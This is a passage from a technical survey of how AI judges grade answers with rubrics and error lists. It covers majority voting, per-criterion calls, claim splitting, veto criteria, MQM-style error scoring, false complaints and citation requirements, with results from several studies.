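The opposite mistake also occurred when Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report for never calling a software filter a necessary safeguard, even though the report described the filter correctly.

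The strongest judges made mostly different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1 percent on reports and 20.6 percent on coding sessions. A second judge from another company may therefore catch errors that the first one misses.

Asking the same judge repeatedly helps less. If a judge marks a criterion correctly with probability p on each attempt, a majority of three independent attempts is correct with probability

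p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each vote has a 0.8 probability of being correct, the majority of three independent votes is correct with probability 0.90, but if each has a probability of 0.3, the majority's falls to 0.22. Voting therefore makes a judge that is usually right more accurate and one that is usually wrong less accurate. In coding sessions, nine votes raised Kimi K2.6's score by 2.7 points and lowered gpt-oss-120b's by 3.6. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed across eight runs on 97.2 percent of criteria, but this consistency alone does not show that the verdicts were correct.

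### One criterion at a time or the whole list

A developer can send each criterion to the judge separately or save money by sending the whole list at once. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample of their items, having the judges reason before each verdict.

| Judge and items | Whole list | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Easy | 79.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1, Hard | 59.0% | 63.2% |
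| Qwen2.5-32B, Easy | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Hard | 57.6% | 62.8% |

The large gains on the Easy items are partly circular, because an item counted as Easy when four models, including GPT-4.1, independently agreed on a verdict, and that verdict became the label. The Hard items give a fairer comparison, and the gain on them was only 4 to 5 points.

RuVerBench has human labels, so it avoids this problem. Peng and colleagues found small and mixed effects on research reports when a judge considered two to four criteria together. On coding sessions, every judge they tried lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 lost 5 points with two criteria and 35 with five. The exact sizes are uncertain because the test used only a fifth of the benchmark, and that fifth probably contained only about 30 unmet coding criteria. Still, losses this large and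 consistent suggest that separate calls are worth the cost when the judge has to search a long record.

Separate calls also brought judges' results closer together. Pan and colleagues had three judges assess the same answers from one small model. When the judges received the whole list at once and gave no reasoning, GPT-5.1 found 55 percent of the criteria met and GPT-4o found 80 percent. With separate calls and reasoning, the three judges' figures ranged from 62 to 74 percent.

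### Splitting an answer into claims

A judge can also divide the answer into claims, as in the medical search test, and check each one against a reference. In theory, small claims are easier to check than a whole answer.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared this method with a single overall judgment. Four judge models from three companies labelled answers as supported by the reference, partially supported or unsupported. For the overall judgment, the models used a short rubric that covered correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to style. The prompts for the two methods had the same inputs and a similar level of detail.

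The answers came from three question sets, with 200 questions each. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and its faulty answers state those misconceptions. ASQA questions can be read in several ways, and QAMPARI questions have a list of correct answers. For ASQA and QAMPARI, Zhang made faulty answers by keeping only half of the listed answers, so everything in them could be true. The table shows the share of faulty answers that each judge labelled correctly.

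| Judge | ASQA: claims | ASQA: overall | QAMPARI: claims | QAMPARI: overall | TruthfulQA: claims | TruthfulQA: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.5% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 98.5% | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 62.0% | 92.5% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.0% | 46.5% | 86.5% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 12.5% | 45.5% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 93.0% | 87.0% |

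Judging with the overall rubric was better for spotting incomplete answers, and claim-by-claim checking was slightly better for spotting false ones. One ASQA question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 and adds that work on the arch began only on 26 October 1928. The faulty answer gives only the first date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the answer into claims, it found one claim, confirmed it and labelled the answer supported. When it used the overall rubric, it identified the missing arch date.

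A judge can find what an answer leaves out by splitting the reference into claims and looking for each one in the answer, because a list of the answer's own claims does not include the missing ones. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 95.0 percent of the incomplete ASQA answers, GPT-4.1 87.0 percent and Gemini Flash Lite 74.5 percent. The method used 28 to 29 percent more tokens than the overall judgment.

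The false-alarm rates in this test were low, at most 6 percent, but every sound answer was an exact copy of the reference. In a smaller test with answers that models wrote freely, the judges that split the reference accepted only 16 to 38 percent of the full answers. Nobody had checked that those answers were complete, so some of the rejections may have been right. Still, the pattern resembles the false alarms that a reference caused on news summaries.

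It also matters whether an omission should count as an error. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, nine of the incomplete ASQA answers seemed acceptable, such as one that gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date it was passed. By those labels, claim-by-claim checking did better for all three judges tested, though only by one or two answers.

#### Why the prompts have to match

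Earlier comparisons of claim-by-claim and overall judging often gave the two judges different amounts of instruction. If the claim-by-claim judge gets a page of careful directions and the overall judge is only told to rate the answer, the directions may explain the better results. Matching the prompts removed most of the claim-by-claim judge's advantage, and the benefit of splitting the answer into claims then depended on the kind of error. Earlier evidence for splitting is therefore weaker where the overall judge had a bare prompt.

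The match was not perfect, because the overall rubric mentioned completeness and the main claim-by-claim prompt did not. To check whether this mattered, Zhang used a claim-by-claim prompt that also mentioned completeness on 50 ASQA answers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78 percent with that prompt and 88 to 94 percent with three versions of the overall prompt.

The output format may also have held claim-by-claim judging back. It put the verdict before the list of claims, so a judge could decide before writing down any claims. The experiment is a fair test of these prompts, but a judge that has to check every claim before giving its verdict might do better.

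### How separate verdicts become a score

Even a judge that marks every criterion correctly can produce a misleading score. Most rubrics use a weighted sum like the HealthBench formula.

Suppose a rubric for the thyroid question has 20 criteria worth one point each, and one of them requires a safe starting dose. One answer recommends a hundredfold overdose but meets the other 19 criteria. Another gives a safe dose but leaves out three minor pieces of advice.

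| Answer | Weighted sum | With a veto on the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose, everything else correct | 19 / 20 = 0.95 | 0 |
| Safe dose, three minor omissions | 17 / 20 = 0.85 | 0.85 |

The dangerous answer scores higher because 19 easy passes outweigh one serious failure. Giving the dose criterion more than 3 points would reverse the order of these two answers, but the answer with the overdose would still outscore a safe answer with enough minor omissions. A veto criterion avoids this by setting the whole score to 0, or capping it, whenever the answer fails it.

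A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. In the weighted sum above, each wrongly failed criterion lowers the score by 0.05. With four veto criteria, if the judge wrongly fails sound answers on 5 percent of criteria and its mistakes are independent, 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent, of sound answers would score 0. A veto therefore suits a few serious errors that the judge can recognise reliably. It has no effect when the judge wrongly marks the criterion as met.

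Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, proposed a way to find this weakness before using a rubric. Their failure score retention is the highest score an answer can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. When all weights are positive,

failure score retention = 1 − (smallest weight of an essential criterion / total weight).

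For the thyroid rubric it is 0.95. They also found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to less essential criteria. GPT-5.5 played the five experts who decided which criteria were essential, so human specialists might disagree about some of those cases.

#### Removing the most important advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed their scores on weighted checklists. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points on average, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point. Naming one more concrete item, without any analysis, raised it by 7.3 points.

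They tried to fix this by grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. Grouping removed the reward for naming an extra item, but deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, probably because many answers had already failed another criterion in the group and had no credit to lose. The researchers' full method, ProRubric, also adds a failure clause to each group that withholds the group's credit if the answer makes a specified error. For example, a clause might apply to any answer that delays urgent care. With these clauses, deleting the key advice lowered the score by 2.2 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test lowered it by 5.8, compared with nothing under the weighted sum.

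How the criterion scores were combined also affected what a model learned from training on them. Training on the weighted sum raised a small Qwen model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer suited the patient's situation, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With ProRubric, the rubric score rose to 35.0, and because of ProRubric's vetoes, the score on the physicians' criteria fell less, to 36.8.

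### Whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict without a fixed formula for combining the scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely such verdicts follow from the judge's own criterion scores. Their judges compared pairs of answers from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard Auto on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale.

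The researchers looked for the weights that best predict the overall verdict o from the five scores f₁ to f₅:

o = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b₅f₅ + remainder

They also tried a version of the model that includes squares and products of the scores. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in verdicts that the better of the two models explains.

| Judge | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
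| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

A developer reading the criterion scores from the last of these judges would learn almost nothing about why it preferred one answer over another. Scores for most pairs of criteria also had rank correlations above 0.93, so a judge's separate scores for style and correctness may largely repeat one general impression.

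Some of the unexplained share could be legitimate, though Feuer and colleagues treat it as a failure to follow the rubric. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject at hand. A judge that gave correctness more weight in mathematics than in creative writing would be following instructions, but one fixed set of weights would predict its verdicts poorly. The study also covers only one benchmark, and its judges are now old.

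*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found the same problem with a stricter rule. An answer could win only if it did at least as well as the other on all five yes-or-no criteria and better on at least one. If one answer passed three criteria and the other passed the remaining two, neither won, and the instructions explicitly ruled out deciding by majority. Judges sometimes chose a winner anyway. In all 577 such cases where the choice stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped, they picked the answer that passed more criteria.

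The numbers attached to a rubric's levels can change a judge's verdict. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reverses the numbering, so that the best answer might be described under 1 instead of 5, and then converts the scores back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement was never higher after the reversal than when the same judge simply repeated its grading, and in most it was lower.

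A total that a program computes from separate verdicts is easier to explain, because it follows from them exactly, but it is not necessarily better. In the clinical training experiment, having the judge score the whole checklist at once, instead of adding up separate verdicts, recovered nearly 40 percent of the loss on the physicians' criteria. A judge that gives its own overall score can mark an answer down heavily for one dangerous mistake, which a weighted sum cannot do unless someone has given that mistake enough weight in advance.

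## Listing errors before giving a score

A judge can describe an error in its explanation without lowering the score. For example, it might write that the discount in the shirt solution is slightly off but the method is clear, and then give the solution the same 9 as the correct copy. Doddapaneni and colleagues found such cases in FBI. They took gradings in which the judge had scored the faulty answer and the original equally, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether each explanation reported a mistake. Some did, but the judge had ignored the mistake or considered it too small to affect the score.

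Counting these explanations as catches improved detection only slightly, so the judge had probably not noticed most of the errors it missed. Even this small gain may be overstated, because GPT-3.5-Turbo looked for any mistake rather than the injected one.

A developer can have the judge list every error and then choose a score. The list should make the judge less likely to overlook an error when scoring, but the judge can still give a listed error no weight. Alternatively, a program can compute the score from the list, so that every listed error lowers it. Neither method helps with errors the judge misses, unless having to write a list makes it check more thoroughly.

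### Computing the score from the list

Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, introduced AutoMQM, a prompt that has a model list the errors in a translation. They tested it on Google's PaLM-2 models, which are long out of date, but later work still uses this kind of scoring. AutoMQM copies Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a procedure in which human annotators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. Annotators don't choose an overall score, because people who have to give only a number tend to rush and produce noisy ratings.

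The AutoMQM prompt contains the source text, the translation and sometimes a reference translation. It tells the judge to identify major errors, which are real mistakes of translation or grammar, and minor errors, which are small imperfections or matters of opinion. The judge returns the wrong words with a severity and a category for each error. A program then calculates roughly

score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors).

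The prompt also needs worked examples. Without them, models tended to write lists that were uninformative or hard for a program to read.

The same scheme can grade the two shirt solutions, as in these invented cases:

| What the judge lists | Sound copy | Faulty copy |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong discount, as major | 0 | −5 |
| The wrong discount and the wrong total, both as major | 0 | −10 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
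| The wrong discount, plus an invented major error in the sound copy | −5 | −5 |
| The wrong discount as minor, plus two invented minor errors in the sound copy | −2 | −1 |

The second row shows that the scheme needs a rule for errors that result from earlier ones, since the wrong total follows correctly from the wrong discount. The last row shows that the judge keeps some discretion. It cannot ignore an error once the error is on the list, but it can label one it considers unimportant as minor, which reduces the deduction to one point.

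Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, use a version with a third severity and a lower limit:

score = max(−25, −25 × critical − 5 × major − minor).

One critical error lowers the score to the minimum, much like a failed veto criterion in a rubric. Five major errors also lower it to the minimum, so a sixth has no effect, and an error injected into a poor answer might not change its score.

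Fernandes and colleagues compared scores computed from the models' error lists with scores that the same models gave directly. For individual translations, the computed scores agreed better with human scores, especially for the larger models. The lists also covered more than half of the words that people had marked as part of major errors. But the human scores came from MQM lists with the same kind of penalties, so a judge that works the same way might match them better even if it notices no more errors.

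### Giving the judge a diagnosis

In *ErrEval* (2026), Fu, Wei and colleagues had a separate model look for errors before the judge gave the final score. The judge was evaluating questions that models had written about a passage, such as reading-comprehension questions. They trained a small classifier to recognise ten kinds of error, including vague wording, factual errors and questions that don't fit the intended answer. The judge then received the classifier's diagnosis, with a description of each error relevant to the quality it was scoring.

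The table shows two tests of this method. The first measures how well the judge's scores correlated with human scores, averaged over seven qualities. In the second, the judge decided whether the passage contained an answer to the question. For that test, the paper reports macro recall, which is the same as balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Correlation: alone | Correlation: with diagnosis | Balanced accuracy: alone | Balanced accuracy: with diagnosis |
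|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.238 | 0.320 | 66.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.341 | 0.374 | 75.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.331 | 0.346 | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.370 | 0.409 | 80.7% | 82.2% |

All four judges improved on both tests. Their balanced accuracy rose, so the diagnosis did more than make them harsher. The gain was small for GPT-4o, however. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples, so it gave the judges information that would not appear in a list of errors they wrote themselves.

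Without the diagnosis, Llama 3 gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the questions that people had rated badly for fit with the intended answer. With the diagnosis, the figure was still 81.3 percent. Fu and colleagues note that judges sometimes overlook the diagnosis and keep their original judgment because nothing in the prompt forces them to use it.

#### When the diagnosis is wrong

The benefit of a diagnosis depended on its accuracy. On one set of questions, the correlation between Llama 3's scores and human scores was 0.293 without a diagnosis, 0.462 with the best classifier's diagnosis and 0.504 with one written by people. The correlation rose as the classifier improved during training, and fell slightly when a final round of training made it worse.

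General-purpose models were much less reliable at finding errors than trained classifiers. When Fu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to do the classifier's job without training it, 47.6 percent of the errors it reported were not in the correct labels, compared with 77.3 percent for Llama 3 and 17.5 percent for the best trained classifier. A judge that makes its own list relies on the same kind of prompted model, so many of the errors it lists may not exist.

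Fu and colleagues did not give a judge deliberately false diagnoses in these tests, but a result from Kumar and colleagues suggests that unreliable evidence can lead a judge to make more false complaints. Kumar's group gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the output of a small model that marks which claims in an answer the source supports or contradicts. The share of real errors that Gemini found rose from 0.927 to 0.979, but it also made 5.5 times as many false complaints about sound answers.

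### Choosing an error category and looking up its score

A judge can choose one category for the whole answer instead of adding up penalties. A program then converts the category to a score using a fixed table. Feng and colleagues compared such judges with judges that chose a score themselves, to find out whether grading errors would lead a developer to pick the wrong rule for assigning confidence to a model's answers.

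For two confidence rules a and b, a judge's mistakes shift the comparison by

−2 × Σ wᵢ (pₐᵢ − p_bᵢ)(sᵢ − Yᵢ),

where pₐᵢ and p_bᵢ are the rules' confidence in answer i, sᵢ is the judge's score, Yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and wᵢ is the answer's weight. A negative shift favours rule a. Suppose an answer is correct, rule a gives it 0.7 and rule b gives it 1.0. A judge that wrongly scores it 0 contributes −2 × (−0.3) × (−1) = −0.6 times the answer's weight, which favours the less confident rule. Mistakes that repeatedly push in one direction can therefore reverse the choice, even if the judge's average error is small.

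Feng and colleagues estimated each judge's systematic error by averaging its scores over four runs. They then counted how often this error was in the opposite direction to the human comparison, across 48 combinations of rules and groups of answers.

| How the judge graded | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | MiniMax M3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chose one of five scores | 29 | 21 |
| Gave a score directly | 20 | 20 |
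| Chose an error category, scored from a fixed table | 4 | 4 |
| Filled in a counting form, scored by a program | 4 | 15 |

The category judge did much better than the five-point judge with both models. But a program also scored the counting form, and MiniMax's errors still went in the wrong direction in 15 cases. Having a program compute the score is therefore not enough, because the judge's remaining decisions also matter. The groups of answers overlap, and the counts record only the direction of the errors, not their size or how many wrong answers the judge caught.

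Feng and colleagues' test of their own grader, FactForm, shows more directly what a fixed form changes. The judge fills in five multiple-choice fields about the answer. A program then looks up the score and multiplies it by 0.25 if the judge reports a false statement about what was asked. The judge's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct counts for 10 percent of the final score.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same evidence and grading rules but asked only for a probability that the answer was correct. Correct answers lost an average of 0.082 points out of 1 with the form and 0.114 without it. Wrong answers received about the same credit either way, 0.073 with the form and 0.070 without it. So the form reduced false alarms but did not help the judge catch more wrong answers.

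The exact values in the table mattered little. Feng and colleagues tried 729 alternative tables, and the average of the two kinds of error stayed between 0.073 and 0.081. But a fixed table produces many ties. The form alone separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.949, and adding the judge's own estimate raised it to 0.985.

### Injected errors in scientific papers

Apart from FBI, the studies so far in this section used natural errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) inserted errors into machine-learning papers to test whether models could find them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each changed papers so that one of the main claims no longer held. The researchers discarded an error if the model that inserted it could also find it, which left 713 papers with difficult errors. Five models then read each paper and listed up to ten suspicious excerpts, with the most serious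 first.

| Model | Error in first 3 excerpts | Error in first 10 excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 found twice as many errors when all ten of its excerpts counted. But this measure gives a model full credit for one correct excerpt even if the other nine contain no errors.

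*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, as reviewers of conference papers. Alharbi injected 145 errors into 55 manuscripts and counted an error as detected only if the review gave its location and described it correctly. The models detected 12.1 percent of the errors with an ordinary review prompt and 22.2 percent when the prompt also told them to verify the paper's claims.

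That instruction told the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, and statements about figures against the images. Many of the injected errors were exactly these kinds of contradictions, so the improvement may come partly from naming the right checks, as a short checklist would, and not only from asking for more care.

Neither study compares listing errors with direct scoring. Xi and colleagues collected no scores. In Alharbi's test, every review included a list of weaknesses and a score from 1 to 10, and an error counted as detected if the text described it. The scores would probably have detected errors poorly, since the models' average scores for sound manuscripts stayed between 7.0 and 8.1, even for groups of papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average.

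Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah, in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws deliberately inserted in 13 papers when asked for a general review. It did better when asked specifically for errors. The experiment compared two ways of asking for criticism, but did not compare a list of errors with a score.

None of the studies discussed here compares scoring directly, scoring after listing errors, and listing errors for a program to score, using the same judge, injected errors and harmless edits. The closest test in FBI added a free-form explanation before the score, and net discrimination fell slightly. Because an explanation does not have to list every error, that result does not settle how listing errors first would affect the judge.

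Such a comparison would also need to control for the extra writing. Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate the source text before checking summaries against it, which lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. Restating the grading instructions at similar length lowered it further. So having a judge write more before its verdict does not necessarily help.

### Invented errors

The main cost of error listing is that the judge may report errors that aren't there. Suppose it lists an injected error with probability d and, independently, invents at least one error in any answer with probability q. If every answer with a listed error gets a penalty, then

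detection rate = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − q)

false-alarm rate = q

net discrimination = d(1 − q).

With d = 0.80 and no invented errors, the detection rate and net discrimination are both 0.80. If the judge also invents errors in 30 percent of answers, its detection rate rises to 0.86 but its net discrimination falls to 0.56.

Asking a model for a list can encourage it to invent details. Alharbi's review form had a field for comments on figures, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if the model had received no figures. Half of the reviews based on text alone still described figures that the model had not received.

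#### Longer lists of error types

A prompt that names many kinds of error tends to make the judge report more errors, both real and false. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rubric-as-Experts*, with Qwen3-8B judging Chinese-to-English translations in which people had marked the errors. Precision is the share of words the judge flagged that people had also marked, and recall is the share of words people had marked that the judge also flagged.

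| Error types in the prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed types | 18.2% | 53.6% |
| A few for every translation | 14.8% | 65.6% |
| More for every translation | 15.4% | 66.0% |
| The full set for every translation | 10.9% | 76.5% |
| Chosen for each translation | 22.3% | 69.8% |

In one example, the source refers to differences between Chinese and Western culture, but the translation refers to the culture of "the Midwest". With no detailed error types, the judge flagged only part of the faulty text and no correct text. With the full set of error types, it flagged all the faulty words, but only 31 percent of the words it flagged were faulty.

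Xu and colleagues reduced the false complaints by choosing error types for each translation. A trained classifier first decides whether the translation needs checking. If it does, the system picks relevant error types, starting with a short list and using a longer one only when another classifier predicts that it will help. The first classifier cleared 350 of the 1,109 error-free translations, so the judge never checked them, but it also cleared 36 of the 555 translations with errors. This selection method has to be trained on human-marked examples, so a developer can't get the same benefit just by rewriting the prompt.

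Kumar and colleagues found a similar trade-off on instructions whose requirements a program can check. Giving the judge a list of 25 error types raised the share of violations it found by 7.7 percentage points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 19 points. Net discrimination, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, therefore fell by about 11 points.

#### When a model acts on the list

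Invented errors do more damage when a model revises its answer to fix them. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 answers to the same kind of instructions, with a judge that saw the answer but not the instruction. After one revision based on the judge's complaints, the models had fixed 90 violations but broken 331 requirements they had previously met. In 185 of those cases, the judge had wrongly reported that requirement as violated. When the researchers told the models to revise without giving them any complaints, the models fixed 98 violations and broke 56 requirements.

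A judge that also saw the instruction did better, but its list still had no clear advantage. On a subset of 300 answers, revising after a free-form list raised the share of requirements met by 5.9 percentage points, the same as asking for a revision without feedback. Revising after a score alone, from 1 to 5, raised it by 3.6 points, and revising after a list limited to fixed labels raised it by 1.3. This test measures how much feedback helps revision, not how well the score detects errors.

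### Filtering the list

Lu and colleagues try to remove invented errors by testing whether each correction improves the text. In MQM-APE, one model performs three steps:

1. It lists the errors in a translation.
2. For each alleged error, it writes a version of the translation with that error corrected.
3. It compares the corrected version with the original, twice to reduce the effect of order, and keeps the error only if the corrected version is better.

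A program then computes the score from the remaining errors. In the shirt problem, the judge might correctly object to the 8-dollar discount and wrongly claim that the tax applies to the full price. Correcting the discount improves the solution, so that error stays on the list. Charging 4 dollars of tax on the full 40 makes the solution worse, so the comparison should remove the false complaint. But if the model makes the same mistake about the tax when it compares the solutions, it may choose the wrong correction and keep the complaint.

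The filter helped only a little. For the eight models tested, the share of flagged words that annotators had also marked rose by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The highest share after filtering was 21.4 percent, so the annotators had not marked most of the words that remained flagged. Agreement with human scores on individual translations rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

The filter can't add errors missing from the first list, so Lu and colleagues did not measure recall. The filter could delete a real error if the model corrects it badly or fails to recognise the improvement. The method also takes a fair amount of computation, since a list of n errors requires n corrections and 2n comparisons.

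### Stating requirements and demanding citations

A developer can also try to prevent the judge from making false complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 166 answers that models had written from retrieved passages and in which people had marked errors. They varied whether the judge received the question, whether it received the source passages, whether the prompt stated the requirements that define an error, and whether the judge was a language model or a program built on a small text-comparison model. Running all 16 combinations let them average the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be added.

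Stating the requirements cut the language-model judge's false complaints by 3.59 per sound answer but did not help it find more errors. The requirements seem to have made the judge more selective about what it reported. The whole gain in detection came from the source passages, which raised the share of errors found by 0.322. The researchers chose this breakdown after their planned analysis, which treated the choice of judge as a fourth factor, failed to support their prediction. It is therefore weaker evidence than a confirmed advance prediction would be.

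Kumar and colleagues improved the same judge further by numbering the source sentences and requiring it to cite one for each error. False complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per sound answer, while the share of errors found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. Requiring a citation can lead the judge to drop a complaint when it finds no evidence for it, but the judge can still misread the sentence it cites.

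Even the lower average, 2.88 false complaints per sound answer, is high, partly because the researchers combined the complaints from three runs. If the complaints were spread randomly, only about 6 percent of sound answers would have an empty list, compared with 3 percent at an average of 3.36. In practice, the complaints probably cluster in some answers, which would leave more lists empty. But a developer who rejected every answer with a listed error would probably still reject most of the sound ones.
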